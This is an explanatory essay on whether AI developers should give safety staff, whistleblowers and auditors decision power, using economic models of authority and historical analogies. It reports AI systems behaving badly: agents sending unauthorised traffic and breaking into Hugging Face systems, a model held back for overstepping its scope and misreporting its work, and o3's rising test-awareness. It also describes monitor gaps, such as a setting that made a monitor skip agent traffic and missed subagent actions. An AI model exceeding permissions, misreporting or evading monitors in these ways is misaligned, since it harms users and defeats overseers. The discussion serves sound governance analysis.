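# Whether AI developers must give safety staff, whistleblowers and auditors real influence over decisions

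## Who knows what inside an AI company, and what counts as influence

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI build these models, but they cannot tell from a model's design what dangers it poses. Three groups do most of the work of finding those dangers. Safety staff are employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's systems. Whistleblowers are current or former insiders who report danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, to someone inside or outside the company. Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test the models or check the company's safety practices. An evaluator that checks against a stated standard is an auditor, and one whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems is an embedded evaluator.

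Executives and directors decide what to build and release, and they rely on safety staff, whistleblowers and auditors for much of what they know about the risks. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether this reliance obliges a developer to give these people a say in decisions, and how large a say.

### From training to release

A developer first pretrains a model by training it to predict the text in an enormous collection. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in artificial settings (training environments) and a scoring rule rewards success. The developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, throughout training. When a version is good enough, employees begin using it to write code, run experiments, and train or monitor other models. Finally, the developer may release the model to customers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes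 models that a company uses internally before releasing them from models it never releases.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's path to release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the main protection is a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account of the same post, employees can give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on live monitoring. This makes internal use riskier than release in some ways. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, while employees can rewrite its instructions and connect it to new tools, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*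 (2026) finds no outside accountability for the results.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls a release "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions". The earlier ones it lists include which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Companies also decide whether to start or continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Companies then decide which employees and which agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) may use the model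 internally, and with what permissions. Outsiders know little about how companies make these choices, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that internal rules for them may be largely absent.

The release decision is easier to observe. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, in that a model that keeps strictly within scope may give up too easily when a task gets hard. Setting the bar is therefore partly a matter of judgement, so it matters who decides and what they know.

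### What each informant knows

Safety staff know how good the tests are. An executive may see that a monitoring tool caught nearly all the failures in a trial, but the person who ran the trial knows whether those failures were easy to catch, or whether the trial skipped part of the system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists such weaknesses among the things a developer's internal records can reveal, and adds that the staff who run safety systems know a good deal that nobody has written down.

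They also know what training rewarded. A model can learn to exploit a flawed scoring rule instead of doing the task. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stretch of reinforcement learning, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Behaviour that appears midway through training can be undetectable in the finished model, so the people who watched the run may know something that no later test will reveal. Anthropic has acknowledged that its reviews failed to catch some problematic training environments beforehand, and that it has not measured how well those reviews work.

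Near misses are harder, because the people closest to them may not recognise them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026. Only an audit in July revealed its wider significance, and by then agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case supports listening to staff, but it also shows that listening would not have been enough, because the engineers did not understand what they had seen.

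Whistleblowers can often reveal who raised a warning, who overruled it, and whether the company kept to its own published rules. Directors may not know that an executive overruled an objection. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that disclosures by insiders are probably the only way for the public and regulators to learn whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards. The article, by a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers, adds that nearly all of them had first raised the matter informally and then tried an official channel. If the same is true in AI companies, management could usually have had the information before outsiders did.

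In November 2026 Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their newest internal models, and that several thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. The article draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources and doesn't count the doubters, so it shows that the worry exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

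Outside evaluators can compare companies, and they are more detached from a project than the people building it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that developers' own tests fall short because developers cannot foresee all the risks of what they build, and because they are pursuing speed and market position while they judge whether it is safe. METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An executive at one of these companies would not normally have access to the other three companies' internal models.

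Evaluators who keep their distance from a company, though, know less about how it works inside. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that changing a single software setting gave an agent's traffic the wrong label, so the monitor skipped it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Working on site may narrow that gap, because, as they also note, employees may tell evaluators more in informal conversation than through formal channels, possibly including concerns they have not raised with management.

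Many developers publish risk reports, in which they assess how dangerous their systems are and argue that their safeguards suffice. But readers of these reports cannot question the company. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it asked the company more than two dozen questions and found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reader with only the published text could not have checked the parts that relied on that evidence.

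Some gaps in public disclosure are deliberate and defensible. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to disclose much more, but accept that publishing full details could help competitors, attackers or a misaligned model. They propose giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties instead. Other gaps come from bargaining. For its four-company report, METR let participants withdraw silently and redact non-public information about themselves (have it removed before publication). METR also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solid nor central, and said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such choices. The state-commissioned *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treats whistleblower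 protection and outside evaluation as ways to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

### The ladder of influence

Having knowledge and having influence are different things, and influence comes in degrees. Six are worth separating:

1. **To speak safely:** to report a danger without losing one's job, pay or shares over it.
2. **To be heard:** to put the finding before whoever decides, while the decision is still open.
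3. **To get a written answer:** to oblige that person to accept or reject the warning in writing, with reasons.
4. **To publish:** to tell people outside the company, subject at most to limited redaction.
5. **To delay or escalate:** to hold a decision for a fixed time, or to take it to someone who can reverse it.
6. **To stop:** to halt a training run, a release or a running system without anyone else's consent. This is stop authority.

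The ordering, which is original to this reference, ranks powers by how much the holder can change without other people's agreement. Real arrangements do not always grant the powers in that order. An evaluator can have an audit right, meaning a contractual or legal entitlement to see specified information and report on it, and still have no right to an answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the stricter view that warning, auditing and publishing do not amount to control.

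An invented case shows the difference each rung makes. A company plans to release a model in two weeks. A safety engineer finds a gap in the tool that monitors the model when it works as an agent. When the model hands part of a task to a second copy of itself, the tool checks only the first copy's activity. She plants forty forbidden actions in the work of second copies, and the tool flags none of them. The vice-president in charge of the release wants to keep the date.

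With the first rung alone, she can tell her manager or use the company's reporting line, and nobody may punish her for it, but her manager doesn't have to act on what she says. Even this protection is disputed in practice. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

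The second rung gets her into the release meeting or in front of a safety board, a committee of staff, directors or outsiders that reviews risk decisions. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the dismissed researchers addressed their open letter to several such bodies at OpenAI, including its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee. The vice-president hears her out but can overrule her on the spot without saying why, and he can also overrule the board if it only advises.

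On the third rung, he has to write down that he knows about the gap and why he will release anyway, perhaps because he expects few customers to run second copies. He still gets to release, but his name and reasoning are on file, where a director can judge whether the reasoning is sound. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against records that log an objection only after the decision, when it can no longer change the outcome.

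At the fourth rung, she can take the finding to a regulator or the public, or an outside evaluator can publish it. The company's lawyers can ask for redactions, which is reasonable in this case because a full description of the gap would teach an attacker how to get past the tool. An evaluator might also need to repeat her test before publishing. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's November 2026 terms at OpenAI, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The vice-president can still release the model on the day the finding appears.

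On the fifth rung, she can delay the release. She can freeze it for, say, five working days while colleagues repeat her test, or bypass the vice-president and take the dispute to the chief executive and then to the directors. They can lift the hold, and it expires if nobody acts.

The sixth rung makes her consent a condition of release. The company cannot release the model until the tool covers second copies or she changes her mind, and nobody can overrule her. The directors can still rewrite the rule or remove her from the post, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can fire someone with such a power. Stop authority also requires a working switch. OpenAI has built a control that cuts off output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, IT之家 reports, but a fast switch does not settle who may give the instruction.

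She might be wrong, perhaps because her forty tests don't resemble anything customers will do. A false alarm on the lower rungs leads to a meeting and a memo, or some embarrassment if it becomes public, but on the top two it delays the release. Much of the resistance to those two rungs comes from the risk of such a delay.

The vice-president has formal authority over the release, meaning he has the recognised right to decide, until the rules give her a veto. But if he cannot assess the monitoring tool himself and does whatever she advises, she has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision. In the economic model behind these terms, real authority often lies with whoever is better informed.

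### Three senses of "must", and five positions

Whether the company *must* give her any of these powers depends on what "must" means. It can mean that the company has a practical need to grant them in order to stay informed. If brushing her off teaches the next engineer to keep quiet, the company needs to give its staff more influence for its own sake. This is a claim about how people behave, and evidence can refute it.

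"Must" can also refer to a legal duty, under a statute or a contract. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, extends whistleblower protection to some staff at frontier developers, as Transformer explains, and requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Whistleblower protection covers an engineer who raises a concern, but requiring the developer to delay a release because of that concern would take a further rule.

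"Must" can also express a moral claim about what a developer owes to the people who bear the risk. Customers and bystanders could suffer from the failures that the tool misses, and they take no part in the release meeting. This claim could hold even if the company would have learned everything anyway and no law applied. An argument for one sense of "must" does not establish the others. For example, proof that silenced engineers stop reporting would be a good reason for a protected channel, but it would not settle whether the public is owed a veto.

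Five positions divide the field:

- A developer that depends on what these people know has to share decisions with them, because people whose warnings change nothing will stop giving them.
- Safety staff should advise and executives should decide, because someone has to weigh the danger against everything else and answer for the result.
- Outside evaluators should see everything and publish what they find, but leave the decisions to others.
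- The rights to speak, inspect and stop must come from law, because a company can withdraw whatever it grants voluntarily.
- Developers can find out what they need to know for themselves, so their need for information gives nobody else a claim to a share in decisions.

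## The argument that depending on people's knowledge means sharing decisions with them

People who think a developer has to share decision-making start from a claim about bargaining. Those who have information a decision-maker needs can withhold it or stop looking for it, and they have little reason to find or share it if speaking up changes nothing. The decision-maker therefore has to offer them something in return, and a say in the decision is an obvious offer. This claim is much older than AI, and the historical evidence for it concerns taxes.

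### Rulers who could not see the harvest

A ruler who wants to tax farmers needs to know roughly what they grow. He loses revenue if he guesses too low, and people resist complying if he guesses too high, according to Democracy Digest's summary of a review from *The Economist*. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, the political scientist David Stasavage (2020) argues that rulers with this problem tended to govern alongside councils or assemblies, an arrangement he calls early democracy. The members knew what local people could pay, and their consent made the tax easier to collect. Rulers whose officials could survey the land and record its yields had less need for such councils.

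Stasavage mainly contrasts medieval Europe with China. According to a note on the book by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, China's emperors could get their way without asking for consent because they had a central bureaucracy that monitored production, raised taxes and conscripted soldiers. Medieval European kings had no comparable bureaucracy. Stasavage also tests the idea on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a database of anthropologists' accounts of societies around the world. Where crop yields vary a lot over short distances, a ruler cannot judge one village's harvest by its neighbour's, so councils should be more common there. He reports that they are. He treats bureaucrats and councils as alternative solutions to the same problem.

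A separate comparison of 31 premodern societies, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, points to the same conclusion. Independent Media Institute's *Scale Raises the Ceiling but Fiscal Foundations Determine Whether Autocracy or Democracy* (2026) reports that larger and more complex societies did not automatically become autocracies, and that how a state raised its money mattered more than its size or complexity.

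This evidence is correlational, and information was only part of what the farmers had to bargain with. Rulers also needed them as soldiers, and coercion alone does not work on people who can move out of the ruler's reach, as the Cato Institute notes in its review of the book. The database is also a crude measure of influence, because it records whether a council existed but not what it could do. It counts a council that the ruler merely consulted the same as one that could refuse him.

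The order of events seems to have mattered too. Central bureaucracies were hard to dismantle once they existed, and early democracy vanished in many places. But according to Diplomacy and Commerce's account of Stasavage's argument, where government by consent came first, a state could add a bureaucracy later without becoming despotic. If companies behave like kingdoms in this respect, which is very uncertain, safety staff should secure a formal say before the developer builds monitoring tools that make it less dependent on them.

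### Leaving, speaking up and keeping quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to goes wrong. They can leave (exit) or try to change things from within (voice). Managers listen more closely to someone who could leave, so the possibility of exit makes voice more effective. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to complain.

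Both responses occurred at Anthropic in September 2026. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress-testing of alignment (whether a model's aims match what people intend), stayed and said publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Coxon's warning reached the public, but his resignation meant that Anthropic no longer had his input in its meetings.

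Staff can also stay but share less of what they know. In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, Freeman and Lazear (1995) tried to explain when this happens. Works councils are elected bodies that most Western European countries require in companies above a certain size. They have a right to information and consultation, and in Germany some decisions need their agreement. Freeman and Lazear start from the familiar problem that factory workers who know how to speed up a job may not tell their supervisor, because the company might respond by cutting the pay per piece or running the line faster.

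Their proof uses a simpler case, in which a company asks its workers how much pay they would give up for a better fringe benefit, such as a pension. Some love the idea and others only like it. If the enthusiasts are honest, the company will cut their wages to the lowest level they would accept and keep nearly all the gain from the deal. So they pretend only to like it. The company learns nothing, and both sides miss a deal that each would have preferred. Freeman and Lazear conclude that workers won't give information truthfully until they have some control over how the company uses it.

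Warnings about hazards don't fit this proof very well. An engineer who reports a broken monitoring tool is not giving away a bargaining position. If she keeps quiet because she fears for her job, protecting her from reprisals removes that reason without giving her a vote on the release.

The proof applies better when a person objects to how her knowledge would be used. Suppose a researcher discovers a signal inside a model that appears whenever the model misbehaves. The training team could use the signal to train the misbehaviour away, but might end up with a model that misbehaves without producing the signal. The researcher has a reason to keep the discovery to herself unless she has a say in what the company does with it.

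Freeman and Lazear also predict that employers will grant workers too little power. As workers gain influence, the total gain rises because decisions improve, then falls once too much influence makes them worse. The workers' share of the gain keeps rising throughout. A company that keeps 90% of a gain of 100 is better off than one that keeps 70% of a gain of 120, so employers will grant less influence than would maximize the total gain. Workers would choose more than that level, because their share keeps growing.

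Many American companies voluntarily set up councils in the 1920s, and at their peak these covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Most companies abandoned them over the following decade. Workers complained that the councils gave them no real power, and when business worsened, many companies took back what little they had given and cut wages without consultation. This fits the prediction, although trade unions were also growing and there was a depression during the same period.

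There is less evidence that councils improve what a company knows. Freeman and Lazear knew of no statistical study showing that the information passing through councils made companies and workers jointly better off. They cited one study of Japanese consultation committees, in which more effective committees were associated with higher profits. Nearly every manager in the interviews they drew on named delay as a major drawback.

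They model the delay as a huddle in American football, where a team can stop to plan one play or run two without planning. Two attempts that each have a 29% chance succeed at least once 49.6% of the time, so a huddle that raises the chance of a single play to 50% is just worth the lost attempt. Speed is valuable in this example because a failed play leaves time for another. If a failed release does irreversible damage, the second attempt is worth much less and the case for stopping to consult is stronger.

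### Who decides, and who bothers to look

Aghion and Tirole (1997) model the bargain mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the source of the distinction between formal and real authority. A boss and a subordinate have to choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some would turn out very badly, so neither will pick one blindly. In the case of an AI company, the boss is management, the subordinate is the safety staff, and the projects are ways to proceed with a model, such as releasing it now, releasing it with fewer permissions or retraining it first.

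The model needs only a few quantities:

- **E** is the probability that the developer finds out for itself which option it prefers.
- **e** is the probability that the staff find out which option they prefer. Searching costs them e²/2, so each step towards certainty costs more than the last.
- **1** is the developer's gain from its favourite option, and **b** is the staff's gain from theirs.
- **α** is the share of its full gain that the developer can expect if the staff's favourite option goes ahead. If α is 1, their choice suits it perfectly.
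- **β** is the share of b that the staff can expect if the developer's favourite goes ahead.

Aghion and Tirole also let the boss choose how hard to search. Holding E fixed and ignoring what the developer spends on its own search makes the effect of authority easier to see.

Suppose the developer keeps the right to decide. With probability E it knows what it wants and takes it, whatever the staff have found. Otherwise it approves their proposal if they have one, because a blind guess would be worse. The staff can therefore expect Eβb + (1−E)eb − e²/2. They choose the effort that makes this as large as possible, which gives:

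e = (1−E)b

Developer's gain = E + (1−E)eα

Now suppose the staff hold the right to decide. They take their own favourite whenever they have found it. If they have found nothing and the developer knows what it wants, they accept its suggestion, since βb is better than nothing. They expect eb + (1−e)Eβb − e²/2, and the results become:

e = (1−βE)b

Developer's gain = αe + (1−e)E

The staff search harder when they hold authority, because β is less than 1 here and the developer can no longer overrule them after they have done the work. The table sets b at 0.8 and β at 0.3 and varies the other two quantities.

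| E | α | Staff effort if developer decides | Developer's gain | Staff effort if staff decide | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.640 | 0.661 | 0.752 | 0.726 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.907 | 0.584 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.456 | 0.752 | 0.426 |

With E at 0.2 and α at 0.9, the developer does better by giving up the decision. It gains about 0.081 from the staff's extra effort and loses about 0.015 from cases in which both sides know what they want and the staff's choice wins. If α is 0.5 instead, the gain is only 0.045 and the loss grows to 0.075, so the developer should keep the decision. With E still at 0.2, the gain and loss are equal when α is about 0.63.

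When E is 0.9 and the developer decides, the staff almost stop searching, but this hardly matters because the developer usually knows the answer already.

So the developer gains from sharing decisions when it knows little and the staff want nearly what it wants. If it knows nothing at all, though, it will approve whatever the staff propose, so giving them the formal right to decide changes nothing because they already have real authority. With α at 0.9, the developer's gain is 0.72 either way.

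This is more than the 0.661 the developer gets if it keeps the decision when E is 0.2. A developer that knows a little interferes enough to discourage the staff but doesn't know enough to do without them. It can raise E by improving its own monitoring, but with these numbers E has to pass about 0.61 before the developer is better off than in complete ignorance.

In the same model, staff might keep an early clue to themselves if it would help the developer investigate. With E at 0.2 and the developer in charge, staff expect 0.64b if the developer stays ignorant and only 0.3b if it learns what it wants, so they are better off saying nothing. If staff held the decision, a better-informed developer could only help them, because it could make suggestions but not overrule them. Aghion and Tirole add that when interests are close and passing on information takes some effort, subordinates may instead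 communicate more than people who can decide for themselves.

A boss can encourage subordinates to search for information without giving up the formal right to decide. A boss with too many matters to supervise, or too little time, ends up approving what subordinates propose. A patient boss can also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. That reputation would do little for safety staff, since releasing a frontier model is clearly an important matter.

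Aghion and Tirole's predictions about which decisions a boss should hand over conflict for AI developers. They expect bosses to keep decisions that matter a great deal to them or affect the rest of the firm, as a major release does. They also expect bosses to delegate when the work is new and experience offers little guidance, which is equally true of work on a frontier model.

### When listening is enough

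A developer could also ask its staff what they know and then decide for itself. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) found that a boss gets better results by letting a better-informed subordinate decide than by deciding from the subordinate's report, unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to the boss's uncertainty.

Suppose, for example, that the right amount of testing for a model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the engineer knows it. She always wants 0.1 more than her boss would want if he knew what she knows. If she names an exact figure, he will suspect padding and subtract it, so she will pad more, and he can't rely on the figure. The most she can credibly tell him is whether the right amount is above or below 0.3. He then chooses the midpoint of that range, and his average squared error is about 0.031. If he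 lets her decide, she overshoots by 0.1 every time, and the squared error is 0.010.

When she wants 0.3 more than he does, he cannot believe anything she tells him, so he picks 0.5 and gets an error of 0.083. If he let her decide, the error would be 0.090, so he should keep the decision.

Dessein's result depends on the engineer being unable to prove what she knows, but often she can prove it. In the invented case of the two-week release, she can show anyone her forty planted actions and the empty list of alerts, so the vice-president does not have to wonder whether she is exaggerating. The result applies instead to knowledge that is much harder to demonstrate, such as her sense that nobody has yet thought of the worst test and her judgement of how customers will use a second copy of the model.

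The argument may also fail for decisions with only two answers. *Accept or Reject* models the choice to approve or reject a project and finds that listening and delegating lead to the same outcome when the boss has no information of his own. Deciding whether to release a finished model is close to that kind of choice. How much to test the model and what permissions to give it inside the company are matters of degree, and for those Dessein's reasoning still favours delegating.

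*Informational control and organizational design* finds that Dessein's ranking reverses if the boss can limit how precise the expert's information is. A developer could do this by restricting which logs its safety staff may read, but it would then know less about its own dangers.

A better option may be to divide the decisions between management and safety staff. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, studied two activities that are each worth more when the other goes well. He found that a boss can gain by giving a subordinate control over one of them, because the subordinate then communicates more openly about both. Testing and release look like such a pair. Management could let safety staff decide the test plan and keep the release decision.

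### What supporters ask AI companies to do

Rosenbacke and colleagues want much more than that. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that ability. They propose three measures.

Under the first, every consequential decision has a named owner. Before anyone acts on it, the company records who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course, and it later adds the outcome. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, while the names of objectors would stay with an independent supervisor.

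That supervisor is the second measure, a team inside each company with the same access as an employee. The participating companies would pay for these teams through a common fund, so that no company pays its own. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. At the end of this process, the supervisor could stop any action on a short, published list. The paper suggests that the list include starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The person with the authority to stop these actions would not report to the chief executive. The design borrows from bank supervision.

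Finally, each company would publish how long every new generation of model took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team took to review it, with the scope of the review fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that neither figure is proof that a system is safe, because a long review can be a bad one. They want to expose what they call review debt, which builds up when a company starts on its next model while serious questions about the last one remain open.

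For now they ask only for publication, which any company could do alone. Stop authority would come later, first through a contract that takes effect once a set number of companies have signed it, and eventually through law.

Their evidence for this is mostly a list of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to vehicle recalls. Because they chose the examples themselves, the list shows that the idea is familiar, but not how often it works. They acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not establish that the measures would succeed. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

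The bargaining claim also doesn't quite lead to this proposal, because the power to stop goes to an outside supervisor, not to the engineer who found the problem. She gains a reason to speak if the supervisor acts on what she says. But managers may become more guarded. They may withhold a doubt from someone who can halt the project, even if they would share it with an adviser, for the same reason that staff in Aghion and Tirole's model withhold information from a boss who might overrule them.

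*Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's early 2025 commentary for Brookings, suggests a milder approach in which staff could press for an elected representative on the company's board and for bodies like works councils to advise executives. The case rests on the scarcity of expertise. An unnamed AI specialist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though that number had since grown, and standout researchers were receiving packages of $5 million or more a year. The author also points out that when one board dismissed its chief executive, staff got him back by threatening to leave en masse.

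That episode shows that AI staff can reverse a decision made at the top. It is weaker evidence that they would use such power for safety, since they wanted their boss back. Staff who build models may want different things from staff who look for dangers in them, and the builders are probably more numerous. Freeman and Lazear show that if everyone votes for as many candidates as there are seats, and the majority has enough candidates of its own, the minority wins no seats. They suggest drawing members at random, like a jury, as one remedy. An AI company's works council might need reserved seats for safety staff if it is to pass on what they know.

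The proposed councils would also be only advisory. If they were set up voluntarily, the American experience of the 1920s suggests they would not last long.

### Whether staff can really hold anything back

All these proposals are weaker if staff have little choice about telling the developer what they know. A company can replace an uncooperative employee. Brookings concedes that others take the place of those who resign, "often with similar ideas", and its estimate of scarcity covers people who can build frontier models, not people who can check them. Employees who own shares gain from a successful release and lose if a disaster ruins the firm, so ownership might encourage either silence or warnings, even if they have no vote on the decision. An employer can also write a duty to report hazards into the employment contract and dismiss people who break it.

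These pressures apply mainly to what people already know and do much less to make anyone look for more. In the invented case, the engineer found the gap because she thought to plant forbidden actions in the work of second copies. No contract could have specified that test beforehand, and if she hadn't thought of it, nobody would have noticed that anything was missing. The bargaining claim is most convincing for this kind of initiative, which is what e represents in Aghion and Tirole's model.

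But authority raises initiative in the model because staff are assumed to search only to get the option they prefer. Many safety researchers presumably chose the work because the dangers worry them, and they might look just as hard without any power. Suppose their effort stays at 0.64 whoever decides, with E at 0.2 and α at 0.9. Then giving up the decision gets the developer no extra effort and lowers its gain slightly, from 0.661 to 0.648, so the argument for sharing no longer holds. Only evidence can settle whether people in real organisations stop looking or stop speaking when their warnings change nothing.

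### Whose gain counts, and what a veto adds

These calculations count the developer's gain and leave out the public's. The omission matters most when safety staff care about bystanders and management cares chiefly about releasing before its competitors. Their interests are then far apart, so α is low and, in the model, the developer does better by keeping the decision. But the public might most want the staff to make the decision in these cases.

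So the economic argument supports "must" only in the practical sense. The historical argument has the same limit, since it explains why rulers listened to people who had crops to tax. Bystanders who might suffer from an AI system have no inside knowledge to trade, so their claim to a say needs some other basis. Aghion and Tirole write that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal. This right is narrower, but it doesn't depend on the boss's gain.

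The model also gives staff a different power from the one campaigners usually want for them, which is a veto. Authority in the model lets staff choose the option, while a veto only lets them refuse one. In the model's standard version, each side's favourite option leaves the other better off than doing nothing. Informed staff would therefore never use a veto, because they get βb from accepting the developer's choice and zero from blocking it. A veto would not make them search any harder unless they could trade it for something they wanted more.

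A veto starts to matter when safety staff think the developer's preferred option is worse than doing nothing, as with a release they consider reckless. It then rewards them for finding grounds to stop the release and gives them less reason to look for a repair that would let it go ahead.

Economists who write about vetoes in organisations have mostly studied a boss's veto over a subordinate. Dessein finds that a boss who delegates a decision but keeps a veto usually does worse, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007) disputes this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. Neither result is much evidence about a veto held by staff.

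Aghion and Tirole briefly discuss splitting authority among several superiors with different aims. They suggest that this may make it more likely that one of them blocks a project, and may also give each of them more reason to become informed instead of relying on the others' recommendations. If that holds for AI companies, giving safety staff a veto could also lead management to learn more about the risks.

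Stasavage's councils are a closer match than anything in the economic models. A council could refuse to consent to a tax, and the ruler then had to bargain or go without the money. A safety engineer with a veto would be in a similar position with her vice-president, as long as he could not replace her with someone more agreeable.

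## The argument that safety staff should advise and executives decide

People who want executives to keep the final decision can agree that safety staff should be heard, but they oppose giving them a veto. A reckless release can hurt bystanders, but a delay has drawbacks too. Customers go without a useful product, the company loses income that could have paid for more safety work, and a less careful competitor may release first. Safety staff specialise in the risks of release, so on this view one identifiable executive should make the decision.

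OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the rules for catastrophic risks that the company issued in April 2025, follows this principle. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes every final decision on whether to deploy a model and accepts whatever risk remains. He is also responsible for giving the safeguards enough resources, so he cannot blame someone else if they lack staff. If three parties had to agree to each release, each could blame the others when it went wrong.

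### False alarms and too many vetoes

Even a good safety engineer will raise more false alarms than true ones if most releases are sound. Suppose 5 in every 100 planned releases are dangerous, and she objects to 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. She will object to 4 dangerous releases and 9.5 sound ones, so about 70% of her objections will be mistaken. If she has a veto, each mistaken objection delays a sound release.

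Each additional veto also makes a release more likely to be blocked. The table covers a hypothetical case in which several reviewers are each as accurate as she is and make mistakes independently, and any one of them can block a release.

| Reviewers with a veto | Dangerous releases blocked | Sound releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 96% | 19% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 47% |

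The sixth reviewer catches almost nothing that the other five would have missed, but blocks a further 6% of sound releases.

This argument is much stronger against the sixth veto than against the first. One veto prevents 4 dangerous releases but causes 9.5 needless delays, so it is worth having if a dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless delay. For the sixth, the ratio would have to be about 4,400. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A release that led to harm on that scale would easily do more than 2.4 times as much harm as a needless delay.

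Errors also occur when safety staff only advise. The executive has to tell the engineer's four good objections from her nine or ten bad ones, and he consults her because he can't judge objections like these well himself.

### Who answers for the decision

Safety staff also disagree with one another. Under OpenAI's framework, deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level takes "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the chair of the company's advisory group settles disagreements that its members cannot resolve.

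Some of these disagreements are about how much risk to accept. Two engineers can agree that a release carries a 1% chance of serious harm and still disagree about whether 1% is acceptable. Skill in testing models doesn't settle that question, and developers haven't settled it in advance. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers they studied states its limit as a combination of severity and probability. Without such a limit, an engineer with a veto would impose her own tolerance for risk on everyone else, just as an executive who decides alone does.

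Neither safety staff nor executives are elected. Safety staff's incentives probably lean towards caution, because people will blame a safety officer for a disaster she let through, but few will notice a useful product that came out three months late. Executives' incentives lean the other way. Supporters of executive control argue that executives answer to more people. Directors can dismiss them, as OpenAI's board briefly did in November 2023, owners can press for new directors, and courts can hold the company liable.

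That reply has two weaknesses. First, bystanders don't own the company, and a lawsuit after a disaster comes too late for the people it hurt. Second, directors may be told too little to hold anyone to account. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many directors work part-time and rely on management for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company.

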